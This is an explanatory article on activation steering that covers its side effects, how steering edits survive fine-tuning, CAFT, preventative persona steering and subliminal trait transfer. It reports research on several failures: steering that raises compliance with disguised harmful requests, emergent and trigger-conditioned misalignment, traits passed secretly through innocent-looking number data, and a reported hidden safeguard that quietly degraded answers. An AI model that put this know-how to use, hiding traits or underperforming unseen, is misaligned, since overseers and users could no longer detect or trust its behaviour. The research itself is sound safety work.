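Conditional steering limits the damage by applying the vector only when a prompt's activations meet a chosen condition. The airline might choose a condition that detects questions about baggage. Siu and colleagues found that this usually preserved the intended effect with fewer side effects than steering every prompt without safeguards. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the condition, so the vector was applied too often.

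Goyal and Daumé show that a side effect can also escape a test aimed at the right behaviour. In one experiment, they steered models to follow a passage in the prompt even when it contradicted what the models had learned. For example, a model may know that Arkansas won the 1994 college basketball championship, but the passage says Duke did. The steered model should answer "Duke". Without a passage, or with an irrelevant one about Kentucky's title in 1996, it should still answer "Arkansas". With a difference-of-means vector, Llama-3.1-8B gave these shares of correct answers:

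| Passage in the prompt | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts what the model learned | 35% | 52% |
| None | 49% | 48% |
| Irrelevant | 46% | 25% |

The models seemed to keep their own knowledge in the test without a passage, but not in the test with an irrelevant one. Accuracy with irrelevant passages fell for all five methods on all four models, including from 25% to between 1% and 8% on Qwen-2.5-7B. The training examples included questions without a passage, to protect those answers, but none with an irrelevant passage. The vector apparently made the models rely more on any passage, whether or not it answered the question.

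The same pattern affects safety. Goyal and Daumé also steered the models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. The models still refused most of the openly harmful requests, but all the methods made them more likely to comply with disguised ones. The researchers found that disguised harmful requests produce activations close to those of harmless requests, which would explain why a vector that encourages answers to one also encourages answers to the other.

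*Steering Externalities* (2026) finds that steering a model toward aims unrelated to refusals, such as better reasoning or more consistent formatting, can also weaken its safety. Neither study tested brevity, but formatting is similar enough that the airline should repeat its safety tests after adding a brevity vector, and include disguised requests.

### Switching it off and tuning it

Despite these risks, steering is unusually easy to reverse. The weights never change, so switching the vector off restores the original model exactly, whereas hundreds of accumulated weight edits are hard to separate. The airline could use the vector on its phone app, where long answers are awkward, and leave it off on the website. If the chatbot starts omitting deadlines, an engineer can immediately lower *α* from 1 to 0.5 and test again.

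A reviewer can also read the contrasting texts to see what the edit was for, though the vector itself is no more readable than a weight change. Steering requires access to the model's activations, which companies that rent a closed model usually don't have. Goyal and Daumé consider prompting the most practical option for these companies.

Fine-tuning the model can still change what a vector does. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) tests steering meant to reduce social stereotypes in both pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models but mostly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones, and overall scores did not show the difference. The study suggests that fine-tuning brings unrelated behaviours closer together in activation space.

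Da Silva and colleagues also found that, on average, training after pretraining improved the results of function vectors and worsened those of task vectors, even though they made new vectors for each model. After fine-tuning its chatbot, the airline should therefore rebuild the brevity vector from the original texts and rerun all the tests, because rebuilding the vector may not be enough. Engineers can also write steering into the weights or apply it during training, but later training then poses different risks.

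### Use in audits and a deployed model

Auditors can also use the same kind of vector to measure a model. In the brevity example, they would calculate *h* · *u* without changing *h*. hugobowne's *White-Box Interpretability* reports that Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview used vectors made from contrasting examples to measure whether the model represented a situation as a test. Measuring this way avoids the side effects of steering, but the vector may still pick up something other than test awareness.

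Anthropic also announced steering as a safeguard in a deployed model. The system card for Claude Fable 5, which Willison (2026) quoted on 10 June, describes restrictions on requests to help develop frontier language models. The safeguards would make the model less effective rather than have it refuse, using methods "such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", and would not be visible to users. Anthropic estimates that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to a longer quotation in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion. The wording doesn't establish that steering vectors ever altered a customer's answer.

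Zvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic withdrew the hidden safeguards within 48 hours, after strong criticism. Requests that trigger the restrictions now go visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8. Steering can be reversed this quickly, but so can a prompt change. Steering also makes a hidden restriction hard to detect from outside, because a user who gets a weaker answer can't tell whether the model was steered or did badly on its own.

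## Steering written into the weights, then fine-tuned

A steering vector has an effect only if the software that runs the model applies it. If the airline hands its chatbot to a contractor who uses standard software, the answers may go back to their old length. To avoid this, engineers can write some kinds of steering into the weights, which is called embedded steering. The edited model runs wherever the original did, with no extra computation. But if the contractor then fine-tunes the chatbot, training changes the same weights that hold the edit. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, measured how much of the steering's effect survives.

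### Folding a direction into a matrix

In the brevity example, the direction was *u* = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), and doubling the part of the activation (5, 4, 2) that lies along *u* gave (9, 6, 6). Suppose a matrix *W* with columns (5, 4, 2) and (2, −2, −1) produces such activations from a two-entry input *z*. The input (1, 0) then gives (5, 4, 2).

Multiplying the part of the output along *u* by 1 + *a* gives

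*Wz* + *a* *u*(*u*ᵀ*Wz*) = (*W* + *a* *uu*ᵀ*W*)*z*

The matrix in brackets doesn't depend on *z*, so an engineer can calculate it once and store it in place of *W*. With *a* = 1, the new matrix has columns (9, 6, 6) and (2, −2, −1). With *W*, the input (1, 1) gave (7, 2, 1), which has a dot product of 6 with *u*. Doubling the output's component along *u* while the model runs gives (11, 4, 5), and the new matrix gives the same result.

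Adding the vector *v* = (2, 1, 2) can't be folded in this way. With *v* added, the input (1, 0) should give (7, 5, 4), and (2, 0) should give (12, 9, 6). But doubling the input to a matrix always doubles the output, so any matrix that turns (1, 0) into (7, 5, 4) must turn (2, 0) into (14, 10, 8).

Some networks add a trained constant, called a bias, after multiplying by a matrix, and *v* could be stored there. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) lists the biases of 18 language models. Thirteen have no biases, including two that Glass and colleagues used, and the other five have none at the end of a layer, where *v* would have to be added. An engineer could add a bias, but then the contractor's software would have to support the changed design.

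Editing one matrix scales only what that matrix contributes. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, point out that changing a layer's weights alters what the layer adds to a token's vector but not what it passes along from earlier layers. Steering after the layer alters both. Glass and colleagues therefore edited many layers to embed brevity. They used an automated search to choose the strength for each layer, aiming for shorter answers with little change to the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. In preliminary tests, using *a* = 1 everywhere had made the models produce broken text.

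### Two edits and two kinds of training

Glass and colleagues used five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They made two edited versions of each, one that answered more briefly and one that refused fewer requests. The refusal edit is a useful test of durability because refusals are easy to count and ordinary training data contain some examples that work against the edit.

Glass and colleagues then trained every edited model in two ways, 20 runs in total. Supervised fine-tuning used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers. RLHF ran for about 420 steps on prompts from an Anthropic dataset. Both kinds of training could change every weight, which the researchers considered the worst case for an edit.

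To test the refusal edit, they gave each model 100 harmful prompts and had another language model label each answer as a refusal or not. To test brevity, they measured the average length of answers to 300 questions that normally call for long explanations. Each question came with an instruction to answer very briefly, so the test measures how much a model shortens its answers when asked. The airline wants short answers without having to ask, and would need to test that separately.

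### How much of the effect survived

Glass and colleagues measure retention with a ratio called behavioural preservation:

preservation = (original − fine-tuned) / (original − steered)

Each term is a refusal rate or an average length. Llama-3.1-8B refused 96% of the harmful prompts originally, 1% after the edit and 51% after supervised fine-tuning, so preservation was (96 − 51) / (96 − 1), or 47%. Its brief answers averaged 169.8 tokens originally, 85.1 after the brevity edit and 70.2 after supervised fine-tuning. Preservation was 118%, above 100% because training shortened the answers further. A negative value means that the fine-tuned model differs from the original in the opposite direction to the edit.

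| Model | Refusal edit, supervised | Refusal edit, RLHF | Brevity edit, supervised | Brevity edit, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 100% | 118% | 109% |
| Llama-3-8B | 56% | 101% | 122% | 102% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −4% | 89% | −3% | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15% | 98% | 29% | 113% |
| Average | 31% | 98% | 73% | 103% |

On average, the refusal edit kept 31% of its effect under supervised fine-tuning and 98% under RLHF. The brevity edit kept 73% and 103%, but no single model was close to the 73% average. Under supervised fine-tuning, the three Llama models kept all their brevity, SOLAR lost all of it, and Qwen lost most of it. The percentage exaggerates Qwen's loss, because its answers were short to begin with and grew by only about 10 tokens.

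SOLAR and Qwen also lost more of the refusal edit than the other models did. The difference probably lies in the models themselves, because all five received the same kind of brevity edit and these two did worst on that as well. The refusal edit, however, took a slightly different form in SOLAR and Qwen than in the Llama models, which might also explain why they lost more of it.

Fine-tuning can also change refusals and answer lengths in an unedited model. Glass and colleagues checked this for two of the four combinations. Supervised fine-tuning raised the refusal rate of the unedited SOLAR from 60% to 79%, while the edited SOLAR reached 62%. In the table, the edit appears as completely lost, but the edited model still refused less often than the unedited one after the same training. If we compare edited and unedited models after the same fine-tuning, about 38% of the refusal edit's effect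 remains on average, rather than 31%.

The same comparison weakens the brevity result under RLHF, which shortened the unedited models' answers too, from an average of 107.8 tokens to 95.9. Allowing for this, the brevity edit kept about 86% of its effect rather than 103%. No such comparison is available for brevity under supervised fine-tuning, so the Llama models' answers may have stayed short because the edit survived or because this training shortens answers anyway.

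### An intact edit that no longer works

Fine-tuning could have weakened the edits simply by reversing them in the weights. To find out, Glass and colleagues calculated a vector recovery ratio:

*ρ* = (‖*u*ᵀ*W*_tuned‖ − ‖*u*ᵀ*W*_steered‖) / (‖*u*ᵀ*W*_original‖ − ‖*u*ᵀ*W*_steered‖)

The row *u*ᵀ*W* lists how strongly each entry of the input drives the output along *u*, and ‖*u*ᵀ*W*‖ is the length of that row. In the small example, the row is (6, 0) in the original matrix and (12, 0) after the edit. *ρ* would be 100% if fine-tuning brought the row back to (6, 0), and 1% if fine-tuning only lowered it to (11.94, 0).

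Across the 20 runs, *ρ* averaged 0.4% and never reached 2%. A more direct measure compares the whole change from fine-tuning with the exact opposite of the edit. By that measure, fine-tuning cancelled at most 0.79% of the edit in any run. The highest value came from SOLAR with the refusal edit, after supervised fine-tuning. More than 99% of the edit remained in that model's weights, yet the model refused about as often as it had before the edit, so finding an edit in the weights doesn't show that it still works.

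Glass and colleagues also found no significant correlation between recovery in the weights and recovery in behaviour (*r* = 0.23). Twenty runs are too few to rule out a moderate link, but even if one exists, the weight changes are so small that simple reversal of the edit is unlikely to explain the recovery in behaviour.

The behaviour must have returned by another route, which the study doesn't identify. Fine-tuning may have changed the edited matrix in a way that barely affects these measures. Suppose it changes the row from (12, 0) to (12, 1). The row's length rises from 12 to 12.04, so *ρ* is about −0.7%, and the more direct measure is exactly zero, because the edit altered only the first entry and training altered only the second. For the input (1, −6), the output along *u* was 6 originally and 12 after the edit, and it is 6 again after fine-tuning. Training has cancelled the edit's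 effect on this input, even though the entry that the edit changed is still 12.

Real matrices have thousands of input entries and allow many more such changes. Fine-tuning changed the edited matrices about 2.9 times as much along the steering direction as along random directions, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Changes in other layers could also compensate for the edit. Gröger and colleagues compared activations before and after fine-tuning on 17 tasks and found that full fine-tuning shifted the activations of different inputs in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to the mean shift. Fine-tuning can therefore act much like a steering vector. If the brevity edit raises an activation's projection on *u* from 6 to 12, a later layer can restore the old value by subtracting 6 along *u*, without any change to the edited matrix.

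The model might also start to use different directions for the same behaviour. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found features in base models that began responding to harmful instructions after chat training. Intervening on these features confirmed that they affected refusal. Something similar could happen when an edited model learns to refuse again.

How the model recovers the behaviour matters because an overseer may want to repeat the edit. Glass and colleagues suspect that the old direction no longer controls the recovered behaviour, in which case steering along it again would do little. But if fine-tuning only restored the old projection, as in the example with (1, −6), steering along the same direction should still work. They didn't steer the fine-tuned models again. They also didn't report how far the activations pointed along the old direction before and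 after fine-tuning, which would help distinguish the two cases.

They advise testing the behaviour again after any further training. Where the software gives access to activations, they prefer steering while the model runs, because an engineer can then recompute the vector for the fine-tuned model.

### Do losses follow the training data?

Glass and colleagues attribute the losses to how strongly the training opposes each edit. They estimate that about 0.1% of OpenOrca's answers are refusals, or roughly 260 of the examples used. These directly reinforce refusing, which the refusal edit had suppressed. OpenOrca has no comparable examples explicitly encouraging long answers, and the brevity edit survived better on average.

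The Llama models fit this explanation well, since they kept all of the brevity edit and lost about half of the refusal edit. SOLAR fits badly, because it lost the whole brevity edit although hardly any examples explicitly opposed it. Perhaps training on answers of normal length is enough to undo brevity in some models. If so, counting only the examples that contradict an edit underestimates how much the training data weakens it.

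The explanation must also account for RLHF, where the refusal edit kept 98% of its effect although a similar share of the data opposed it. Glass and colleagues argue that the signal is sparser in RLHF because the dataset contains only prompts and the reward model gives harmful answers a low score. Supervised fine-tuning provides examples of refusals, whereas in RLHF the edited model has to produce a refusal itself before training can reward it. After the edit, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 1% of harmful prompts, so it would have had few refusals to learn from.

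The two kinds of training also used different datasets, and supervised fine-tuning took more than twice as many steps with a learning rate ten times as high. Supervised fine-tuning changed the refusal-edited matrices along the steering direction about three times as much as RLHF did. The refusal edit may have survived RLHF mainly because the training was gentler. Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to the training method.

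They also never varied the share of opposing examples, which would be the most direct test. Someone could fine-tune copies of one edited model on OpenOrca with no refusals, the usual 0.1%, and 1%. If the first copy kept the edit and the others lost more of it as the share of refusals rose, the explanation would hold. If the edit faded even without refusals in the data, general disturbance from fine-tuning would be a better explanation. Opposing data is a plausible cause of the losses in the refusal edit, but the study doesn't show how much of it an edit can withstand.

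The study also doesn't compare the steered models with models that learned to be brief through ordinary training, so we can't tell whether embedded steering is more fragile than trained behaviour. Glass and colleagues didn't test LoRA either. They expect the edit to stay in the weights with LoRA too, but the behaviour might still not last.

### Using an old vector on a related model

If a steering vector kept outside the weights still works on the fine-tuned model, the engineer doesn't need to rebuild it.

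Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues tested this within model families in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2026, first released in 2025). They used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train one vector for each layer of a model, without changing the weights. Then they moved the vectors to another model in the family with the same number of layers and the same activation size. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests for vectors trained on the base model. The last column gives the gain as a share of the gain from vectors trained on the recipient itself.

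| Recipient | No vectors | Base model's vectors | Own vectors | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 13.4 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8 | 37.5 | 38.9 | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.3 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.3 | 19.5 | 34.1 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 23.4 | 42.8 | 32% |

The base model's vectors helped every related model here, though the versions specialised in mathematics got only about a third of the possible gain. Transfer between other related models was sometimes worse. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 35.8 to 34.8. Sinii and colleagues report this drop as −34% because they measure it against the gain from the model's own vectors, which was only 3.1 points.

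The Llama result depends on the chat template, the fixed text that software puts around a user's message. For the figures above, Sinii and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the base model's template. With the template they used for it in their other experiments, it scored 11.8 without vectors, 11.7 with the base model's vectors and 26.1 with its own. Transferring the vectors no longer helped, although the weights and vectors were the same. An engineer who tests an old vector should therefore use the same template that will be used for customers' messages.

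The airline's brevity vector comes from averaging contrasting texts. Training a vector instead can give quite different results. Across nine behaviours, Gröger and colleagues' trained vectors produced the intended behaviour 68% of the time, compared with 17% for the best of three kinds made without training. Evidence that trained vectors transfer may therefore not apply to a vector like the airline's.

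*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. Zhuang and colleagues averaged activations to make a vector that stops a small reasoning model from going back over its work too often, then applied it unchanged to two related models of the same size. The average answer shrank from 1,660 to 1,147 words in one and from 1,323 to 1,016 in the other. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose by 15.4 and 8.6 percentage points, respectively. Part of that gain may come from more answers finishing within the test's length limit. They didn't make separate vectors for the two related models, so we don't know how much better those would have worked.

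An engineer usually can't add a steering vector from one model to a model of a different size, because the vector has the wrong number of entries. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) gets around this by learning a map from a small model's activations to a larger model's and applying that map to the steering vector. According to the paper, another group had mixed or negative results with maps of this kind.

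## Keeping an edit in force during training

In most of the cases so far, engineers edited a model, trained it further and then measured how much of the edit remained. They can also keep an intervention active during training. Freezing the edited layers does this for an existing edit. The methods in this section instead influence what the model learns, so engineers have to recognise the unwanted behaviour before training starts.

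### Taking gender out of a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to decide from a short biography whether a person is a nurse or a professor. The training data included only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could learn to get every answer right by recognising gender instead of profession. They then tested it on equal numbers of male nurses, female nurses, male professors and female professors.

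The classifier uses Pythia-70M, a small language model, to turn the biography into a vector, and a final linear layer to turn the vector into a decision. Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split the language model's activations into features, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's decisions. They then inspected the 67 remaining features, reading the passages in which each was most active and looking at the words it made more likely. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely. Another responded to "RN" and "nurse".

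The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the profession, including the one that promoted "husband", and set them to zero. They then retrained the final layer on the same biased biographies, keeping these features at zero. They call the method SHIFT.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Profession correct, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
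| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After retraining the final layer | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The third column shows how often one could guess the person's gender from the classifier's answer, where 50% is chance. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups. The edited classifier did nearly as well as one trained on all four groups, although it had no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors.

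### Why retraining did not bring the bias back

Suppose the final layer receives only two inputs. The first, *p*, is 1 for a nurse and 0 for a professor. The second, *g*, is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The biased classifier calculates the score *p* + 3*g* − 2 and outputs "nurse" if it is above zero.

| Person | Before the edit | *g* set to zero | After retraining | *g* restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
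| Female nurse | 2 | −1 (wrong) | 2 | 5 |
| Male nurse | −1 (wrong) | −1 (wrong) | 2 | 2 |
| Female professor | 1 (wrong) | −2 | −2 | 1 (wrong) |
| Male professor | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Setting *g* to zero makes nurses score higher than professors, but all the scores are now below the cutoff. Retraining on female nurses and male professors raises the weight on *p* from 1 to 4, and the classifier then gets all four groups right. The weight on *g* stays at 3, because training changes a weight in proportion to its input, and this input is now always zero. The real classifier improved as soon as the features were removed, but its final layer had also learned its weights with gender present, so adjusting them could improve it further.

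The last column of the example shows what might happen if someone switched the gender features back on. The old weight would affect the output again, and the classifier would label female professors as nurses. Marks and colleagues never removed the edit, so their results don't show how much of the bias would return. They also kept the language model frozen while they retrained the final layer. If training could change the whole model, it might rebuild the gender signal from other features, much as the models in the previous section began to refuse again even though their edit was almost intact.

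### Recognising the right features

A person using SHIFT doesn't need to suspect gender bias in advance, but they do need to understand what each feature responds to. Marks and colleagues planned to try the method on individual neurons too, but gave up because they could interpret hardly any of them. Machine-learning researchers rated the classifier's most important features 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability on average, and its most important neurons 36.0.

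Choosing the features by hand worked better than ranking them by their contribution. Marks and colleagues also used the balanced data to pick the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Removing those gave the same overall accuracy as removing the features chosen by hand, 88.5%, but accuracy in the worst group was only 62.9%, compared with 76.0%.

Blocking the wrong features can make a model worse. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) blocked features in a clinical language model during fine-tuning. Blocking those related to artefacts in the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number related to mortality made them worse. The benefit therefore came from the choice of features, not from restricting the model in general.

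One person can read sixty-seven features, but a chatbot that handles refunds, baggage and complaints would presumably depend on many more. Features that matter only in rare conversations would be easy to miss.

### Blocking a direction throughout fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets training change the language model itself but blocks chosen directions in its activations. Engineers first fine-tune a copy of the model without any safeguard and compare its activations with the original's to find the main directions in which they changed. A person or another model reads the texts that activate each direction most strongly to decide which directions are unwanted. The engineers then fine-tune the original model again, projecting the unwanted directions out of its activations at every step. Moving the activations along a blocked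 direction can't reduce the loss, so training doesn't favour such movement. The engineers remove the block after training.

A common test for such methods is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt blocked one direction associated with a misaligned persona throughout a low-rank fine-tuning run. Broad misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when a random direction was blocked. The model still learned the coding task. With full fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model, blocking the persona direction cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%.

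Checking that the model keeps the coding skill is a lenient test of the method's side effects. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters* that any method that stops a model from generalising at all will look good if the model only has to retain the narrow task. They therefore trained models on data with two traits that both generalise, one wanted and one unwanted. In one of their nine set-ups, the data was reckless advice about extreme sports, written in French. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French on any subject without becoming harmful.

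On average over the nine set-ups, CAFT gave a worse trade-off between the two traits than the best of the other methods. The averages have wide margins of error, and Riché and colleagues didn't follow the original procedure exactly. They found their candidate directions with a model trained only on the unwanted trait and had a language model choose among them. Different directions might have given a better result.

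### Supplying the unwanted trait

In preventative steering, from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), engineers instead add the steering vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, then remove it when training is over.

Suppose the airline fine-tunes its chatbot on conversations in which its best agents solved baggage problems but also flattered the customers. Measure flattery with a single number, and let the conversations call for a value of 6. The chatbot's flattery is *w* + *s*, where *w* comes from the weights and starts at 0, and *s* comes from the steering vector. Training adjusts *w* to minimise

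(*w* + *s* − 6)²

The gradient with respect to *w* is 2(*w* + *s* − 6). With *s* = 6, the gradient is zero from the start, so the weights don't change.

| Steering during training, *s* | What the weights learn, *w* | Flattery once the vector is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| −6 | 12 | 12 |

In every row the chatbot flatters at level 6 during training, to match the conversations. In the second row the vector is too weak to produce all of that flattery, so the weights learn the rest. In the last row an engineer has subtracted the flattery vector, hoping to train a less flattering chatbot. The weights then learn extra flattery to offset the subtraction, and the chatbot ends up more flattering than with no steering.

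In Drake and Eberstadt's full fine-tuning run on harmful medical data, steering away from the misaligned persona by subtracting its vector during training raised broad misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, whereas steering along a random vector of the same size lowered it. They ran each condition only once, on one 7-billion-parameter model, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But blocking the persona direction by projecting it out, with the same data and the same kind of fine-tuning, reduced misalignment, so the two methods are not interchangeable.

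The example also suggests a weakness of CAFT. If engineers block the flattery direction, *w* stays at 0, but the model still can't reproduce the flattery in the conversations. Training will keep pushing the model to reproduce it, perhaps through directions nobody blocked. Preventative steering removes this pressure by supplying the flattery itself.

### Trait scores and side effects

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested the method on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on data showing either flattery or hallucination, and increased the steering strength in steps from 0 to 3. Without steering, fine-tuning raised the trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the scores at strength 3, along with how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set of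 attacks. Nobody was trying to change that compliance rate.

| Trait and model | Trait score at strength 3 | Successful attacks without steering | Successful attacks at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Flattery, Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Flattery, Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
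| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

General ability hardly changed, with MMLU scores varying by at most 2.1 percentage points within each series of runs. But the method only partly suppressed the traits. For hallucination, it changed the response to attacks far more than it changed the trait itself. Most of the shift in the response to attacks had happened by strength 1.25, when hallucination scores were still above 96%.

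Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have made the models less likely to refuse, and steering may have prevented some of this damage. The vector for making things up may also encourage a model to answer rather than decline. If so, steering with it during training would supply some of the extra compliance, and the weights would learn less of it.

This side effect was welcome, but others were not. When Tang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B for flattery, its compliance with the unsafe requests in XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Its compliance rate on HarmBench stayed at 48%, and its score on a third safety test improved. An engineer who ran only HarmBench would have missed the increase on XSTest. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

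Riché and colleagues' results are more favourable to preventative steering, which was one of the two best existing methods in their comparison. The other was inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted trait in the system prompt during training and removes the request afterwards. They tried steering strengths of 1 and 5, and 5 worked better. Tang and colleagues went no higher than 3, so their model's weights may have had to learn the remainder, as in the second row of the flattery example. But the two groups used different data and vectors, so the strengths are only roughly comparable.

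### Traits that nobody can prompt

Preventative steering requires a person to name the unwanted trait before training starts. The airline would have to notice the flattery in its agents' conversations, whereas someone using SHIFT can discover gender bias while reading the features. The model must also already be able to show the trait, because the vector comes from comparing answers with and without it.

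Riché and colleagues tested three cases in which prompts failed to produce the trait: a cipher the model didn't know, hate speech that it refused to write, and flattery in a base model that followed instructions poorly. They had to relax the usual rules for selecting example answers to get any vectors. Preventative steering then worked for the cipher and the hate speech but not for the flattery.

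Their own method, the inoculation adapter, replaces the vector with a LoRA trained only on the unwanted trait. Engineers attach this LoRA with its weights frozen while a second LoRA learns the task, then keep only the second. This worked to some extent in all three cases. Averaged over the nine set-ups, the basic version suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly than preventative steering but kept less of the wanted one. A random adapter of the same size did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, and an adapter for an unrelated trait did clearly worse than the right one. As with the clinical model, the effect depends on someone identifying the right trait.

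### Training on without the vector

None of these studies trained the model further after removing the intervention, so how long the effect lasts is unknown. The flattery example suggests that it would not survive more training on the same data. With *s* = 6, the weights finish at *w* = 0. If the airline then removes the vector and continues training on the same conversations, the gradient is 2(0 + 0 − 6) = −12, and *w* climbs towards 6, as it would have without steering. Training on conversations without flattery would not push *w* up in this way. The airline would therefore have to add the vector again for any training run whose data contain flattery. Engineers using CAFT would likewise have to reapply the block in later training on data that teach the unwanted behaviour.

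A low trait score can also be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three other remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing in harmless data, fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. The models did well on the usual questions but could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the bad training data. Models trained on a mix with only 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers when asked to write them as Python strings. Riché and colleagues found that, after inoculation prompting, telling a model that it is *not* a malicious assistant could bring out the harmful behaviour.

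Training with a steering vector adds no such phrase that could later act as a trigger, but the airline should still test for flattery in the kinds of conversation where the training data contained it. A chatbot that is matter-of-fact about seat reservations may still flatter customers who have lost a suitcase.

### Passing an edit on through training data

The airline may also want to pass an edit to a different model through distillation. A student trained on a steered teacher's brief answers will learn to be brief by imitation. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that steering can also pass to a student through text that shows no visible sign of it.

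Researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B with vectors for traits such as conciseness, happiness and talking like a pirate, and had it write 100,000 sequences of numbers. They then used LoRA to train an unsteered copy of the model on these sequences. The copy's activations shifted in a similar direction to the steering vector, even when that vector was random. When a vector had clearly changed the steered model's behaviour, training on the numbers also changed the copy's answers to ordinary questions, making them more concise, for example, or more like a pirate's.

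The flattery example helps explain why. Steering the teacher causes small changes in which numbers it writes. A model with the same shift in its activations can predict those numbers better, so training moves the weights towards producing that shift. In a related experiment, the teacher had a system prompt instructing it to love cats. Adding the corresponding vector to an unprompted model closed about 32% of the gap in prediction error between that model and one with the prompt.

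This hidden route needs a close match between teacher and student. Training on numbers from a teacher that favoured cats raised the share of answers in which the Qwen model named cats as its favourite animal from 2.0% to 67.7%. In four Qwen models of other sizes, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. Preferences for cats, dogs and tigers didn't pass in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, a model from another developer. Full fine-tuning also passed on less of the trait than LoRA when the teacher was steered, and no preference when the teacher was prompted.

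If the airline replaces its chatbot with a model from another developer, it therefore can't rely on hidden transfer, so the training answers must show the behaviour it wants. If it trains another copy of the same model, the copy may also learn behaviour the airline doesn't want. Suppose the brevity vector also makes the chatbot leave out refund deadlines. Even if staff deleted every training answer that omits a deadline, the copy might still learn the omission from the remaining answers. Blank and colleagues had removed every visible reference to cats from their number sequences, so reading the sequences would not have revealed the preference.

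Someone therefore has to know which model wrote the training data and which vectors were active when it did. Testing those vectors also helps, because across 16 animals, the preferences that a vector could produce directly in that model were mostly the ones that students trained on its data later acquired. The four vectors that had no effect on the model's answers passed on no preference.

The transfer also changes how easily the airline can undo the edit. The airline can switch off the teacher's vector at any time, but the student's version is in the student's weights. When Blank and colleagues reset the student's activations along the learned direction to their original values, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared, but not all of it. They didn't fine-tune the students on anything else afterwards, so it is still unknown whether an edit acquired this way outlasts one made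 by hand.

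## A blocked photo label and a ban on goblins

When a fault turns up in a product with millions of users, a patch outside the model is usually faster than another round of training. In 2015 Google blocked one label in its photo app, and in 2026 OpenAI gave a coding model written instructions not to mention goblins, both without changing any weights.

### The label and the block

Google released Google Photos in May 2015. The app labels the people, places and things in a user's pictures so the user can search for them. On 28 June, according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla*, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that the app had applied the label "gorillas" to a series of photos of him and a friend at a concert. Both are Black, and racists have long used the word as an insult.

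Google apologised and stopped applying the label. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* quotes an executive who also promised longer-term work on "words to be careful about in photos of people" and on recognising dark-skinned faces. Two former employees explained in The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) that the mislabelling happened because the training images had included too few photos of Black people and too few employees had tried the feature before its release.

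The executive's first phrase suggests a narrower filter that would hide the label only in photos of people. To see the difficulty, suppose the model gives every label a score between 0 and 1, and the app shows labels that score above 0.8.

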